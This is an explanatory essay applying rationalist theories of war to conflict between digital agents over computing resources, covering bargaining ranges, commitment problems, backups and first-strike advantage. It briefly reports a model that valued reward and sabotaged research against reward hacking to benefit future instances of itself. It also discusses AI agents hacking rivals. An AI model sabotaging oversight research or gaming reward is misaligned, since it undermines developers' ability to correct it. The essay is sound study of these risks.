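# Offence dominance, first-strike advantage and cheap conflict among digital agents

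## Why rivals usually gain by settling, and what digital agents might change

Suppose two AI agents each want the same data centre for themselves. They could divide its computing time, or each could try to take all of it by breaking into the other's servers. Political scientists developed a theory of this kind of choice for states that dispute territory, and AI safety researchers have since applied it to digital agents, which are AI systems or emulated minds (human minds run as software) that pursue goals. Such agents differ from states in ways that matter to the theory. They can copy themselves, move between machines and keep backups, and they can attack through software, which may use few of their resources.

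Two agents with the same design can still have reason to fight if their goals refer to themselves. An indexical preference is one that refers to its holder, such as "that I survive" or "that my copies own the data centre". Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, they want different things. So do two identical agents that each want "everything to me!". Armstrong contrasts them with an agent that serves a single cause, such as increasing the number of paperclips, and puts that cause above its own life. Two copies of the paperclip agent agree about which outcomes are better, and neither minds which of them holds the data centre.

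*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about clones. If the information an agent uses to model itself stays private to one running copy, two clones "want the same stuff for themselves" when a resource is scarce, so an agent built from the same code as another won't necessarily be its ally.

Nobody knows yet whether AI systems will have preferences of this sort. One set of model weights can play several parties at once, as in a game described in *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, where a single model plays a red, a blue and a green player, each with its own objective. Meinke, replying to a post that predicted indexical goals, finds it plausible that training against other agents would produce them. But an agent that hands parts of a task to copies of itself has a reason to identify with those copies, and Meinke expects that current training contains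 much more of this than of adversarial play. As mild evidence, he cites a model that had learned to value reward for its own sake and tried to sabotage research against reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring) so that future instances of itself could get reward more easily. A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a different expectation, that many misaligned AIs would either have clearly self-regarding preferences or be too unsure of their own values to count on other AIs sharing them.

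Agents can come into conflict without indexical preferences, because two agents that serve different causes can want the same servers. But when agents do have indexical preferences, sharing a design doesn't protect them from conflict.

### The bargaining range

Fighting is wasteful, so whatever division of the prize a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand. The central puzzle in Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist Explanations for War* is what stops two sides from finding a deal they both prefer when both know that fighting will bring them losses.

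In his model, the prize has size 1 and agent A's share is x, so B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. A loses cA by fighting and B loses cB, whoever wins. On average, then, fighting is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A will accept any share of at least p − cA. B will accept any share of at least 1 − p − cB, so x can be at most p + cB. Any division with x between p − cA and p + cB therefore leaves both sides better off than a fight would. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width cA + cB, the total amount that a fight would waste.

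Suppose two evenly matched agents (p = 0.5) would each lose a tenth of the data centre's value in a fight, through wrecked machines and lost computing time. A accepts any share from 0.4 up, and B lets A have at most 0.6. If the data centre has 1,000 servers, any split that gives A between 400 and 600 of them is better for both than fighting. If each agent would lose only a hundredth of the value, A holds out for 490 servers and B concedes no more than 510, so the range shrinks from 200 servers to 20.

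Relative strength moves the range without changing its width. If A would win four fights in five, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. A gets more because it would win more often.

The costs in the model are relative to the stakes. Fearon points out that where two sides have little to gain by beating each other, cA and cB are large even if a war would do little damage. These relative costs can therefore fall in two ways: an attack can consume fewer resources, or the prize can grow. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, adds a third, which is an extreme gap in power. He applies the same model to war between AI systems and humans, but only where their power is roughly comparable, because an extreme gap lowers the costs of conflict and leaves the stronger side little reason to bargain.

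Fearon's result needs three assumptions. There must be a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The prize must divide finely enough for some division to fall within the range. Finally, neither side can be risk-seeking, so each must like getting half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing.

Whether the rivals can find a split they both prefer to fighting can depend on this last assumption. Suppose that each agent is risk-averse and values a share x at √x. An even chance of the whole prize is then worth 0.5 to each, and so is a certain quarter of the prize, since √0.25 = 0.5. Even if fighting did no harm, both agents would prefer any split between a quarter and three quarters. Now suppose that each agent is risk-seeking and values a share at x². A half share is then worth only 0.25 to each, while an even chance of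 everything is still worth 0.5, so no split satisfies both unless the harm from fighting lowers that 0.5 by at least 0.25 for each of them. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such tastes, with Hitler a possible exception, because a leader who keeps taking such gambles can expect to lose the state eventually. That reasoning is weaker for an agent that can restore itself from a backup after it loses.

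### Why rivals fight anyway

Fearon finds that private information and commitment problems can each explain why rivals fight when a deal would give both sides more. He thinks a third mechanism, indivisible prizes, is possible but less convincing. Two familiar explanations of war don't answer the question. One is that each side expected to gain by fighting, which doesn't explain why they passed up a deal that offered each of them more. The other is that no police force stood over them, which does not by itself prevent a bargain.

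Private information is what a side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and its rival does not. Suppose each of the two agents is sure that it would win a fight and lose 100 servers in the process. Each then demands at least 900 of the 1,000, so no split can satisfy both. But rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so if their estimates differ, at least one of them must know something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, except that each also wants a good deal and so has a motive to bluff. An agent that would give way gains by claiming that it would fight. Fearon shows that in his model, if B loses nothing by making such claims, A makes the same demand whatever B announces.

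A then has to gamble. Say p is 0.5, fighting would cost A 50 servers, and A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be 10 or 100. If A demands 510 servers, B gives way in either case. If A demands 600, B gives way half the time and fights half the time, and since a fight is worth 450 to A, the demand is worth 525 on average. A does better to demand 600, which creates an even chance of a war that both would have liked to avoid, depending on a cost that A could not see. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, generalises from this kind of uncertainty to argue that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is close to random.

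Fearon uses the 1904 war between Japan and Russia as an example of hidden strength. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff, who had better intelligence about both armies, put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not usefully share what it knew, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them prepare. An AI agent that has found an undisclosed flaw in its rival's software is in much the same position, because demonstrating the flaw would show the rival what to repair. Goldstein expects information failures to be especially likely between AIs and humans because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently.

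Even when neither side hides anything, rivals can face a commitment problem, in which a deal better than fighting exists but at least one side cannot trust the other to keep it. One source is the advantage of striking first, which can tempt either side to break a truce. Another is a shift in power. Suppose that the two agents are evenly matched today, that A will soon be able to win nine fights in ten, and that each side loses 0.1 of the data centre's value by fighting. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 of the data centre's value from here on. If B waits, A will be able to demand everything, because B's one-in-ten chance of winning a later fight will be worth no more than the 0.1 lost by fighting. Both would prefer a deal that gave B a permanent share of 0.45, but once A is stronger it has no reason to keep such a promise. A can reliably offer B only the use of the data centre until the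 shift comes. If the shift is close, that is worth too little, and B does better to attack.

An attack of this kind, made because the attacker expects its rival to grow stronger, is called preventive. On Fearon's account, the weakening side attacks to avoid the worse peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear a later invasion. Austria-Hungary in 1914 could not rely on a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans, because a stronger Russia would have had good reason to press harder there. Goldstein argues that rapid and uneven growth in AI capabilities would create the same problem.

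The prize can also be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused Stalin's demand for some small islands, partly because the Finns believed he would use the islands to press for more. Computing capacity looks like a prize of this type, since whoever gets more of it may be able to mount better attacks. But Fearon argues that this leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a jump in the odds of victory. Control of the administrator account may therefore be more dangerous to bargain over than servers, because it can't be handed over bit by bit as servers can.

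An administrator account also resembles Fearon's standard example of an indivisible prize, a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon doubts that many prizes are truly indivisible, because rivals can compensate each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* illustrates this with two countries that draw lots for a holy site. After the draw, the loser has no reason to give way unless something binds it to the result.

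Clifton's essay is part of a series written with Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni on conflict among AGIs, AI systems with broadly human abilities. It keeps Fearon's mechanisms and adds miscoordination. Two agents that know each other's strength and can reliably keep promises may still fight because they have made promises that clash. Suppose A commits to fight unless it gets 550 of the 1,000 servers, and B, not knowing this, commits to fight unless it also gets 550. Both may have reasoned well, because a firm demand is a good bet when the other side has probably committed to something modest. A greater ability to make binding commitments does not remove this danger and could, Clifton thinks, make it worse.

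Clifton claims that, a few implausible cases aside, this list is complete for rational agents in conflicts that are harmful by their own standards. Some agents may not mind the harm. A purely spiteful agent would treat its rival's losses as gains, and a purely unforgiving one would rather punish its rival for ever than accept less than it had demanded. Clifton considers these extremes unlikely, but milder versions would shrink the bargaining range and so make every other cause of war more dangerous. Training could produce these milder versions. If developers select agents for outscoring their opponents, an agent can gain by giving up some of its own score to lower someone else's.

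A low cost of fighting does not by itself cause war between agents that know the odds, the costs and each other's commitments, and that can keep their promises. If fighting costs each side 0.01, the bargaining range is narrow, but both agents still do better by settling inside it than by fighting. The same is true at a cost of one millionth. For risk-neutral agents, the range shrinks to a single point, p, only when fighting costs nothing, and even then they are indifferent between that division and a war. Low costs can therefore be dangerous only in combination with some other factor.

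### Offence dominance and first-strike advantage

People often call two further conditions "offensive advantage" without distinguishing them. Offence dominance means that technology makes it easier to take or destroy what a rival has than to protect what one has. First-strike advantage is how much a side's chance of winning rises if it attacks first instead of being attacked first.

Offence dominance and first-strike advantage can each occur without the other. Suppose agents A and B each hold working passwords to all of the other's servers, and each has hidden its attack programs on outside machines that the other cannot find. Neither can protect its servers, so offence dominates. But if A wipes B's servers, B's hidden programs can still wipe A's, so A gains nothing by going first.

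Now suppose that both agents are well defended, and that their only weapon is a flaw in a program they both run. An attack through the flaw succeeds one time in ten, and any attempt exposes the flaw, so the other side can repair it at once. Defence dominates, because nine attacks in ten fail. But only the first agent to attack gets to use the flaw, so it has a one-in-ten chance of taking everything, while the agent that waits has no chance.

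Fearon separates three possible meanings of "offensive advantage", which affect bargaining differently. If it means that attacking has lower costs than defending, the range of deals both sides prefer to war narrows, but no commitment problem follows. If it means that wars more often end in total victory or total defeat, the range may widen, because sides that care most about survival will find war less attractive. The third meaning is that a side's odds of winning are better when it attacks than when it defends, and only this gives each side a reason to break a deal that both prefer to war. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the advantage relative to the costs of fighting.

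Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is then enough to deter an attack. As the advantage shifts towards offence, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they are worst off somewhere in between.

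### Four views of conflict among digital agents

This theory supports four views about digital agents, which lead to different conclusions. The first is that settlements are fragile when agents lose little by fighting, because the bargaining range is narrow and an error, a bluff or a small change in strength can upset a deal. The second is that strong attack gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, so two agents may fight even though both would have preferred a deal. The third is that defence and retaliation keep the peace, because an agent whose copies survive an attack can punish the attacker. The fourth is that digital agents can settle even when they would lose little by attacking, because they may be able to prove what they know and bind themselves to promises in ways that states cannot.

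## The view that cheap fighting makes settlements fragile

A program that attacks another can avoid many of the losses that states suffer in war. An army that captures a factory usually loses soldiers and damages the factory, whereas a digital agent that breaks into its rival's data centre with a stolen password loses nobody and gains machines that still work. If the rival then deletes a thousand of the agent's instances (its running copies), the agent can start a thousand more from the same file. It can also restore an instance with particular memories from a backup (a stored copy that isn't running). Such agents may therefore have a low cost of conflict, meaning that each loses only a small share of the prize by fighting, whoever wins. On this view, a settlement between them is fragile because neither has much to lose by breaking it.

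### Why a war between programs might cost little

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe how AI systems could coerce one another, for example by hacking a rival to limit its resources. They warn that if AI systems get better at attacking and defences do not keep up, such conflict could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. Stealth also reduces the attacker's risk, since a victim that cannot tell who attacked it cannot punish anyone. They add that developers can spread the vast expense of training a system over millions of instances. Losing one instance wastes almost none of that money, provided that a copy of the system survives.

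The economist Robin Hanson described soldiers of this kind three decades earlier in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which imagined an economy of emulations, which he called uploads. An emulated soldier with a recent backup need not fear death, and its commanders risk losing only its body and brain hardware, because they can restore its experience and skills. Yet Hanson saw no clear military implications beyond the general dangers of a sudden change. He treated cheap soldiers as one case of cheap labour, and cheap labour doesn't determine whether attack costs more than defence or how fast a side can build up its forces. Both sides might also field more soldiers, so a war could cost as much as before even if each soldier cost less.

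Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, takes the argument much further, starting with how employers could use emulations. A person's productivity varies with tiredness, distraction and boredom, but an employer could save an emulation at its most productive moment, run a copy for one short task, then delete that copy and use a fresh one for the next. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Employers could also try out teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest. Emulations that care about their own survival would want to escape such a system, but those that put a shared aim first would accept it. Shulman calls a group of the latter a superorganism.

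Competition would then favour the superorganisms. If anyone can rent hardware and copy workers, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an emulation. At that point, a group that is even modestly more productive can outbid everyone else for hardware, and emulations that refuse deletion can no longer afford to run. A country that banned superorganisms could fall behind one that allowed them.

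Willingness to accept deletion also changes how much the losses in a war matter. Shulman imagines a first strike that completely destroys a rival power, but the rival's retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. For inhabitants who care about their own survival, that means a 90% chance of death each. For a superorganism, the loss is no worse than the routine deletions of a working day, because it can use the spoils to build new hardware and fill it with copies.

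### How a lower cost can make war more likely

Agents that know the odds and costs of a fight and can keep their promises do better to settle, however cheap the fight would be. Cheap fighting becomes a danger when one agent is unsure how strong the other is.

The two agents both want a data centre with 1,000 servers. A makes a single demand for a share x of the servers, and B must accept it or fight. A's chance of winning a fight, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. B knows the true value of p, perhaps because it knows how good its own defences are, but A does not. The furthest p can be from the middle of its range is δ, which here is 0.1. The costs of fighting are cA and cB, as before, and c is their total.

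B gives way if the demand leaves it at least as much as a fight would, which means if x is no more than p + cB. A therefore risks a fight only if its demand is high enough. To find the best risky demand, suppose A asks for one more server, which is 0.001 of the prize. If B still gives way, A gains the server. But the extra server may make B fight. If B was only just willing to accept the original demand, it valued the deal and the war equally, so A would have received the whole saving from avoiding war, c, and loses it if B fights. Since p is spread evenly over a range of width 2δ, the chance that the extra server makes B fight is 0.001/(2δ).

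A should go on raising its demand until the expected gain and the expected loss are equal:

(chance that B gives way) × 0.001 = c × 0.001/(2δ)

At that point B accepts with probability c/(2δ), so the chance of war is 1 − c/(2δ). If c is 2δ or more, A does best to make the highest demand that B is certain to accept, and there is no war.

The table applies this to the data centre, with the cost split equally between the two agents. The average waste is the cost of a war multiplied by the probability of war.

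| Total cost of a war | A's best demand | Chance of war | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 servers (c = 0.2) | 500 servers | 0% | 0 |
| 100 servers (c = 0.1) | 550 servers | 50% | 50 servers (0.05) |
| 20 servers (c = 0.02) | 590 servers | 90% | 18 servers (0.018) |
| 2 servers (c = 0.002) | 599 servers | 99% | about 2 servers (0.002) |

As fighting becomes cheaper, A demands more, because it loses less when B refuses. If a war would cost 100 servers, A could safely demand 450, but it does better to demand 550 and accept an even chance of war, which brings it 475 on average.

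The average waste is c × (1 − c/(2δ)), which is largest when c = δ. When the cost c falls from 200 servers to 100, war becomes more likely and waste rises. When c falls further to 20, war becomes more likely still, but waste falls. This assumes that the war is final. If the losing agent restores itself from a backup and the quarrel begins again, three rounds at c = 20 waste 54 servers on average, slightly more than a single round at c = 100.

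A deal is also less likely to survive changes in strength when both sides would lose little by fighting, because the bargaining range is narrower. If each side would lose only 10 servers, an agent that finds a new flaw in its rival's software could easily become strong enough to prefer war to an even split. The two could agree on a new split, but if the agent has to keep its discovery secret, renegotiating is another gamble like those in the table.

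### When lower costs leave the chance of war unchanged

The result is different if A knows its chance of winning, p, and is unsure only how much B would lose by fighting, cB. Suppose cB is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C. If A demands p + d, B fights when cB is less than d, which has probability d/C.

Again, consider one more server. A gains it if B still gives way, which has probability 1 − d/C. The chance that the extra server tips B into fighting is 0.001/C, and A then loses d + cA, because it gets a war worth p − cA instead of a deal worth p + d. The best demand balances the two:

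1 − d/C = (d + cA)/C

This gives d = (C − cA)/2, so the chance of war is (1 − cA/C)/2, or zero if cA is greater than C. The chance therefore depends only on the ratio of cA to C. Suppose the agents are evenly matched, A would lose 50 servers by fighting, and B would lose between 0 and 100. A demands 525 servers, and the chance of war is 25%. If all these losses fall to a tenth, A demands only 502.5 servers' worth of computing time, and the chance of war is still 25%, because what A would lose in a fight and the extra it can extract from B shrink in proportion. The average waste also falls to a tenth.

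The chance of war does change when only one side's losses from fighting fall. If A would lose 5 servers instead of 50, while B could still lose up to 100, the chance of war rises from 25% to 47.5%. If B's highest possible loss drops from 100 to 50 while A would still lose 50, the chance of war falls to zero, because A can no longer gain enough from B to justify the risk. Lower losses are therefore most dangerous when they benefit the side that makes the demand and has to guess how much the other would lose. A digital agent with backups would be in that position if it made demands on an organisation without backups.

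Both calculations depend on how large A's doubt is relative to the costs. When all costs fall together, A's doubt about them shrinks too, but its doubt about strength may not. A hidden flaw in A's software can change the odds of winning as much in a cheap war as in an expensive one, and Goldstein gives reasons to expect that AI capabilities will be hard to measure. Agents might use cheap fighting to reduce their doubt, by testing each other with small attacks. But an attack that relies on a secret flaw also reveals it, so an agent has reason not to use its best weapons in such tests.

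A may also have to guess how much B minds losing copies, and agents could differ enormously in this.

### What an agent loses when it loses a copy

Copying and backups reduce an agent's losses in a conflict only if it accepts a copy as a replacement. Suppose an attack deletes an instance that was last backed up the night before. An agent that wants its lineage (all the copies made from one original) to survive has lost a day's memories and some computing time. An agent that wants its copies to own the data centre has lost a worker it can soon replace. An agent that serves a cause, like Armstrong's paperclip agent, has lost whatever the instance would have done for the cause in the meantime. But an agent that wants this particular instance to go on running has lost everything, because the instance restored from the backup is a different one.

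This difference alone could decide whether two agents fight. Suppose each would lose 10 servers in a fight, and A's doubt about its strength is δ = 0.1, as in the table. If both agents care about their lineages and keep fresh backups, the total loss is 20 servers and the chance of war is 90%. Now suppose the weapons and hardware are the same, but each side's decision-maker cares about its own instance as much as about the whole data centre, and a fight brings a one-in-five chance of deletion. That adds the equivalent of 200 servers to each side's loss. The total is now 420, and A never makes a demand that B would refuse.

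Humans disagree about whether a copy is a replacement. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, and a copy could have both. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Shulman notes that the question was about a successor to the traveller, not a sibling copied from a common ancestor. A restored backup is closer to a sibling, because it has no memory of the deleted instance's last day.

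Shulman and Hanson both compare such a loss to forgetting a night of heavy drinking. Hanson expects evolution to favour emulations that see it this way, because they will take risks that others refuse, such as making a copy for a venture that will probably fail and leave the copy unable to pay for its hardware.

An agent can also accept deletion without thinking that it survives as a copy. Shulman gives the example of a soldier who would give her life for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. He adds that an agent has a motive to train its copies to think along these lines. If it creates two copies and cares about both equally, it will usually get more of what it wants if they also care equally about each other. Meinke similarly expects AI agents to learn to identify with copies to which they delegate work.

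In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that large groups of copies would share values so closely. He observes that successful organisms and organisations enforce loyalty on small scales but achieve much less of it on larger ones. A team, for example, shares values more than a nation does. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them, and their values may change along with their skills. Shulman proposes replacing each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state. Hanson objects that this sacrifices innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what the copies have learned into one mind, and a copy chosen for its average performance may be much worse at each task than a specialist. An army that reset its soldiers every evening would have similar trouble learning from its battles. If it let them keep their memories, some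 might come to regard their own deletion as a real loss, and the army would have more to lose by fighting.

There is slight evidence that states fight less often when people value life more. *The puzzle of war*, an explainer of Fearon's model on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a higher valuation of life, along with nuclear deterrence, among the reasons large wars between states have become rarer. An estimate posted with it finds that the share of the world's population killed in conflicts each year fell by about half per century between 1400 and 2000. But the date accounts for less than a tenth of the variation, and the estimate cannot separate the value of life from other causes. If valuing life more does make war rarer, agents that treat their instances as replaceable would lack one of the restraints that states have acquired.

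### Losses that no backup restores

A superorganism needs hardware to run on, so Shulman's attacker can rebuild with the spoils of war only if its strike leaves working machines. Suppose each power has 500 servers, and retaliation destroys all but 50 of the attacker's, along with the minds running on them. To finish with more servers than it started with, the attacker must capture more than 450 of the rival's in working order. Its strike must therefore eliminate the rival while sparing over nine-tenths of the rival's machines, which a software attack might do but a bomb would not.

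The defender can also destroy what the attacker hopes to capture. Hanson expects emulations to be so afraid of theft that some would house their brains in artificial skulls that self-destruct on command or when someone breaks in. An agent losing a data centre could likewise destroy its machines. Even if it left them intact, the winner would have to check them for hidden programs before trusting them, which would take time and electricity.

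Theft also gives agents that care about their copies a special reason to fear defeat. Hanson warns that pirates who stole just one copy of an emulation could make millions more and torture them into slave labour. An agent that cares only about its present instance would have no special concern for those copies, but one that cares about its whole lineage would regard their capture as far worse than deletion. Identifying with copies can therefore give an agent more to lose from conflict as well as less.

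Large numbers of copies may still depend on a few places. Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* describes an economy dominated by emulations. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects competing clans of billions or even trillions of copies, all descended from at most about a thousand people. He also proposes that emulations might live in a few giant cities. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a review in Scientific American, infers that this would make them extremely vulnerable in war, because a few big bombs could kill the entire population. Backups stored elsewhere could restore the inhabitants, but the cities would still have to be rebuilt.

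Losing trade can matter as much as losing machines. Hanson points out that short people do not rise up and kill tall people, because the two groups are thoroughly mixed, some of their best friends belong to the other group, and a massacre of tall people might be followed by a massacre of blond ones. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore thinks the best way to keep the peace with emulations is to let them live, work and trade with everyone else.

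The same reasoning applies to the two agents. If a war would cost them 20 servers in total, the chance of war in the table is 90%. Suppose that peace also brings each agent trade worth 50 servers, and that a war would end this trade whoever won. The total cost of war then rises to 120 servers, and the chance of war falls to 40%. Agents with nothing to trade would not have this protection.

The two agents have no reason to count harm to bystanders unless somebody makes them pay for it, and this harm can reverse the conclusion that cheap wars waste less. If each war also does 80 servers' worth of damage to other users of the network, wars in which the fighters lose 20 servers do as much harm on average as wars in which they lose 100. If the damage to others is greater, the cheap wars do more harm overall.

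### Agents that mind fighting less

An agent's preferences can make fighting feel cheap even when it destroys a great deal. *The puzzle of war* lists "unreasonable" preferences among the causes of war, and spite is the simplest to add to the model. Let an agent value its own share minus s times its rival's share, so that s = 0 means no spite and s = 1 means that it minds the rival's gains as much as its own losses. If A has such preferences, it values a division x at x − s(1 − x) and a war at (p − cA) − s(1 − p − cB). It prefers the division when

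x ≥ p − (cA − s × cB)/(1 + s).

A therefore behaves like an agent without spite whose cost of conflict is (cA − s × cB)/(1 + s), because A counts its rival's losses as offsetting its own.

If a war would destroy 100 of each agent's servers and A's doubt is again δ = 0.1, agents without spite never fight. If both have spite of s = 0.5, each acts as though it would lose only 33 servers, and the chance of war rises to two in three. A war would still destroy 200 servers in total, so spite wastes 133 servers on average, over two and a half times the most that less destructive fighting can waste with the same doubt.

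Hammond and colleagues say that vengefulness and a bias towards zero-sum thinking make conflict more likely. They suggest that developers might reduce both by changing the human-generated data or the training processes used to make AI agents. Among emulations, competition might also help reduce them. Hanson expects evolution to favour lineages that get the highest long-term return on their wealth, and to eliminate spending that doesn't contribute to this return. That would include spending on hurting a rival for its own sake, unless the lineage grows faster when its rival is weaker.

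A taste for risk has a similar effect to spite, because a risk-seeking agent can prefer a fight to getting the fight's average payoff for certain. Backups weaken Fearon's reason for thinking such tastes are rare, but Hanson's evolutionary argument suggests another limit on them. He expects selection to produce lineages that are roughly risk-neutral over the long term, and thinks this implies that they would value the returns of any short period roughly by their logarithm. Wealth grows by compounding, so a lineage that loses everything in one period has nothing left to grow in the next.

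A lineage with logarithmic values would be very cautious about wars that put everything at stake and almost indifferent to wars over small stakes. If it held 500 servers, it would accept nearly any settlement to avoid an even chance of ending with 1,000 or with none. But the risk in an even chance of winning or losing 5 servers would bother it no more than the certain loss of a fortieth of one server. If selection does produce such values, cheap fighting would lead more readily to frequent raids for small stakes than to wars for everything.

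## The view that strong attack rewards whoever strikes first

Agents that can trust each other's promises do better to settle than to fight, but a first-strike advantage undermines that trust. Each agent can promise not to attack, but its rival has no reason to believe the promise if the agent would gain enough by attacking first. Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to kill the other by stealth. The rivals can end up at war even if neither is spiteful, likes risk or is unsure how strong the other is.

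### Jervis's four worlds

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of offensive advantage in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. For Jervis, offence has the advantage when it is easier for a state to destroy its rival's army and seize land than to defend its own. He divided this into two questions. The first, about offence dominance, is whether a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second, about first-strike advantage, is whether it is better, given both sides' existing forces, to strike first than to absorb the other's blow. Jervis thought the two often go together, because states that expect attack to beat defence will buy forces for attacking and then be tempted to use them early.

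He added another variable, which is whether a state's preparations for attack look different from its preparations for defence. Combining the two variables gives four worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States can protect themselves only by acquiring the means to attack, and nobody can tell a frightened state from an aggressive one. | The security dilemma exists but is milder, because a state can make itself safe without threatening others much. |
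| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may be easy. Peaceful states can identify an aggressor and get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

Software attack seems to belong in the top row. An agent that searches a widely used program for flaws can use what it finds to repair its own machines or to break into its rival's, and the search looks the same either way. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists many characteristics of cyber conflict, including that offence and defence are similar, that warning of attacks is difficult, that signalling intent is problematic, that surprise matters more than elsewhere, and that cyber weapons are likely to be first-strike weapons. Some digital preparations are plainly defensive, though, such as storing a backup at a distant site, which threatens nobody.

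It is harder to say whether attack or defence is stronger in software. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, collects arguments from the literature for both sides. For example, defenders determine the digital terrain where an attack takes place, but attackers choose whom to strike. If attack turns out to be stronger, two digital agents would be in Jervis's doubly dangerous world.

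In a 2013 study of states, Guy-Philippe Goldstein found that cyber weapons increased instability in both a security dilemma model and a deterrence model. He blamed the difficulty of identifying attackers and the lack of clear thresholds for responding to an attack. Two agents that are each other's only serious rival would have less trouble than states in identifying an attacker, but they would find it no easier to define a threshold.

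### When no division is stable

In the earlier calculations, A's chance of winning was the same whoever attacked. Now let A win with probability pf if it strikes first and ps if B strikes first. A will leave B alone only if A's share x is at least pf − cA, which is what A could expect from a surprise attack. B will leave A alone only if x is at most ps + cB. Fearon's condition for a stable division follows:

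cA + cB ≥ pf − ps

In words, the total cost of a fight must be at least as large as the first-strike advantage.

Say A wins six fights in ten if it strikes first and four in ten if B does, so the first-strike advantage is 0.2. If each agent loses 150 of the 1,000 servers by fighting, A refrains from attacking as long as it has at least 450, and B refrains as long as A has no more than 550. The range of stable divisions is therefore 100 servers wide, compared with 300 if the order of attack made no difference. With losses of 100 servers each, only an even split is stable. With losses of 50 each, A refrains only if it has at least 550 servers and B refrains only if A has at most 450, so any split gives at least one of them a reason to strike.

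When striking first brings an advantage, conflict is much more dangerous if agents lose little by fighting. Smaller losses would otherwise only narrow the bargaining range, but here no agreement can hold once losses fall below a certain level, even if the agents know everything about each other.

Peace can also be expensive. An agent that fears attack has to pay for guards, which for a digital agent might mean servers that inspect incoming traffic, stand idle as spares or search its own software for flaws. If it eliminated its rival, it could put those servers to better use. Let g be the share of the data centre's value that the two agents together spend on guarding themselves for as long as the peace lasts. Peace then leaves only 1 − g to divide, while the winner of a war gets the whole prize and needs no guards. A still demands at least pf − cA, but B now lets A have no more than ps + cB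 − g. The condition becomes:

cA + cB ≥ (pf − ps) + g

Suppose the agents are evenly matched and neither gains by going first, but each has to devote 60 servers to guarding itself. In a war, each would lose the equivalent of 50 servers. Peace therefore leaves 880 of their 1,000 servers productive, while a war would leave the equivalent of 900, or an expected 450 for each agent. Peace can't give both of them that much. They would like to agree to stop guarding themselves, but an agent that did so would invite attack.

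Powell (2006) identified this as a distinct cause of war by comparing what a state must spend to deter attacks with what it would lose by trying to eliminate the threat. The two terms on the right-hand side correspond to Jervis's two questions. Offence dominance raises g, because offsetting each dollar of attack takes more than a dollar of defence. First-strike advantage is pf − ps. Either one alone can make peace impossible if the agents would lose little by fighting. If backups and software weapons cut each agent's losses from a war to 10 servers, the two terms need only add up to more than 0.02 to rule out peace.

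The more easily a rival could steal a digital agent's computing time, the more the agent would have to spend on guarding it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, treat CPU cycles, the basic steps of a processor's work, as a form of property, and argue that the safety of brain emulation depends largely on how easily these cycles can be stolen. Emulation appears comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to the cycles, but its arrival is more likely to destabilise human geopolitics if theft is easy.

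Stolen computing time can also increase the advantage of striking first, because the attacker can use it to run more attacking agents. If A and B each have 500 servers and A captures 100 of B's in a surprise attack, A can continue with 600 against 400, and each further capture improves its odds. An army that seizes a town can't turn it into new troops as quickly.

Eckersley and Sandberg apply the same distinction to secrecy. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, publishing the technology openly would make it safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous. They cite some arguments for thinking security is achievable, and so tentatively favour open science and free software. They also conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

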